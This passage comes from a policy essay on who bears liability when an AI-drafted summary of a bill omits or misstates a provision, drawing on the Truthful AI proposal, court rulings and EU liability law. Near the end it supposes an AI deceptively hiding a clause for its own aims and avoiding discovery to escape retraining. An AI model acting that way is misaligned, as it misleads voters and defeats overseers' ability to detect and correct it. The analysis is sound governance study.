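Penalising AI systems for inaccuracy requires a standard for how accurate they should be. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, was an early proposal for one. It suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard does not depend on what the AI intended or believed, which is hard to establish. The report also proposed institutions to evaluate AI systems before use and judge their statements afterwards, and recommended training systems to be truthful. It warned that a body with the power to decide what is true could misuse that power.

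The standard would apply to clear misstatements in a summary, but much less easily to a summary that said nothing false but left out clause 212. Deciding what is true is somewhat easier with a summary, because a judge can compare it with one fixed text.

No institution like those in the proposal judges AI statements in general, but courts have moved some way towards similar standards by applying older laws. The Hangzhou court expected the developer to use the industry's usual techniques and reach the market's average reliability, which resembles asking which mistakes an AI of the time could have avoided. The Munich and Hamm courts were stricter, because their injunctions did not depend on how good the technology was.

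The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, unlike the Hangzhou court, treats software as a product. But it covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a household whose only loss was a higher water bill.

### Error, instructions and the AI's own aims

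Whether an AI drafter's summary should bind anyone depends partly on why it differs from the full text. The AI may have made an honest mistake, its deployer may have told it to hide something, or it may be pursuing an aim of its own.

When an AI-written summary contains an error, the best argument for making the summary binding is that the deployer chose to use the AI and can check its work more easily than readers can. AI-written descriptions are wrong often enough that somebody needs a reason to check them. But a binding summary could give legal force to something the AI made up. Suppose the summary of the water bill falsely promises free water to pensioners. If 20,000 households qualify and each normally pays $600 a year, honoring the promise would cost $12 million a year that nobody proposed or budgeted for. A company that published such an error in a contract summary would bear the cost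 itself, but in a city other households would probably have to, so correcting the summary and holding another vote seems better.

People might also manipulate a chatbot into making generous statements and then try to enforce them. A rule could avoid this by binding the deployer only to summaries it published for all readers.

Opponents of strict rules also worry about innovation. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese newspaper commentary's argument that frequent penalties for such errors could discourage experimentation. A deployer might also withdraw its summariser to avoid liability, which could leave its readers with no summary. These concerns are a stronger argument against large penalties for every mistake than against a duty to compare the summary with the text.

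The case for holding the deployer responsible is very strong when it has told the AI to conceal a provision. As Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* argues, a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, and it should be just as liable if it uses AI. Otherwise it could escape liability by replacing its writers with AI.

Fraud can be hard to prove when an AI drafts the summary. The water company could ask for "the summary most likely to get this bill approved", and the AI might leave out clause 212 without being told to. A rule that required proof of fraud might miss this, but a rule based only on whether the summary departed from the full text would cover it. Investigators might still have an advantage over cases with human drafters, because instructions to an AI usually leave a written record and a hint to an employee may not.

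If the AI hides a provision for its own reasons, the deployer may not benefit from the provision or know it exists. Making the deployer pay still gives it a reason to test the AI and look for hidden provisions. But if the deployer has already taken every reasonable precaution, a larger penalty can only give it a reason to stop using the AI.

An override has an advantage here because it removes the clause's remaining effect without requiring the AI to own or fear anything. But like the water company, an AI that loses only the hidden clause still has reason to try again in the next bill. Threatening to withdraw or retrain the AI might deter it if its aims depended on drafting more bills, but would also give it a stronger reason to avoid discovery. None of the court cases involved an AI with aims of its own, and the training experiments show only that a model can learn to deceive when training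 rewards deception.
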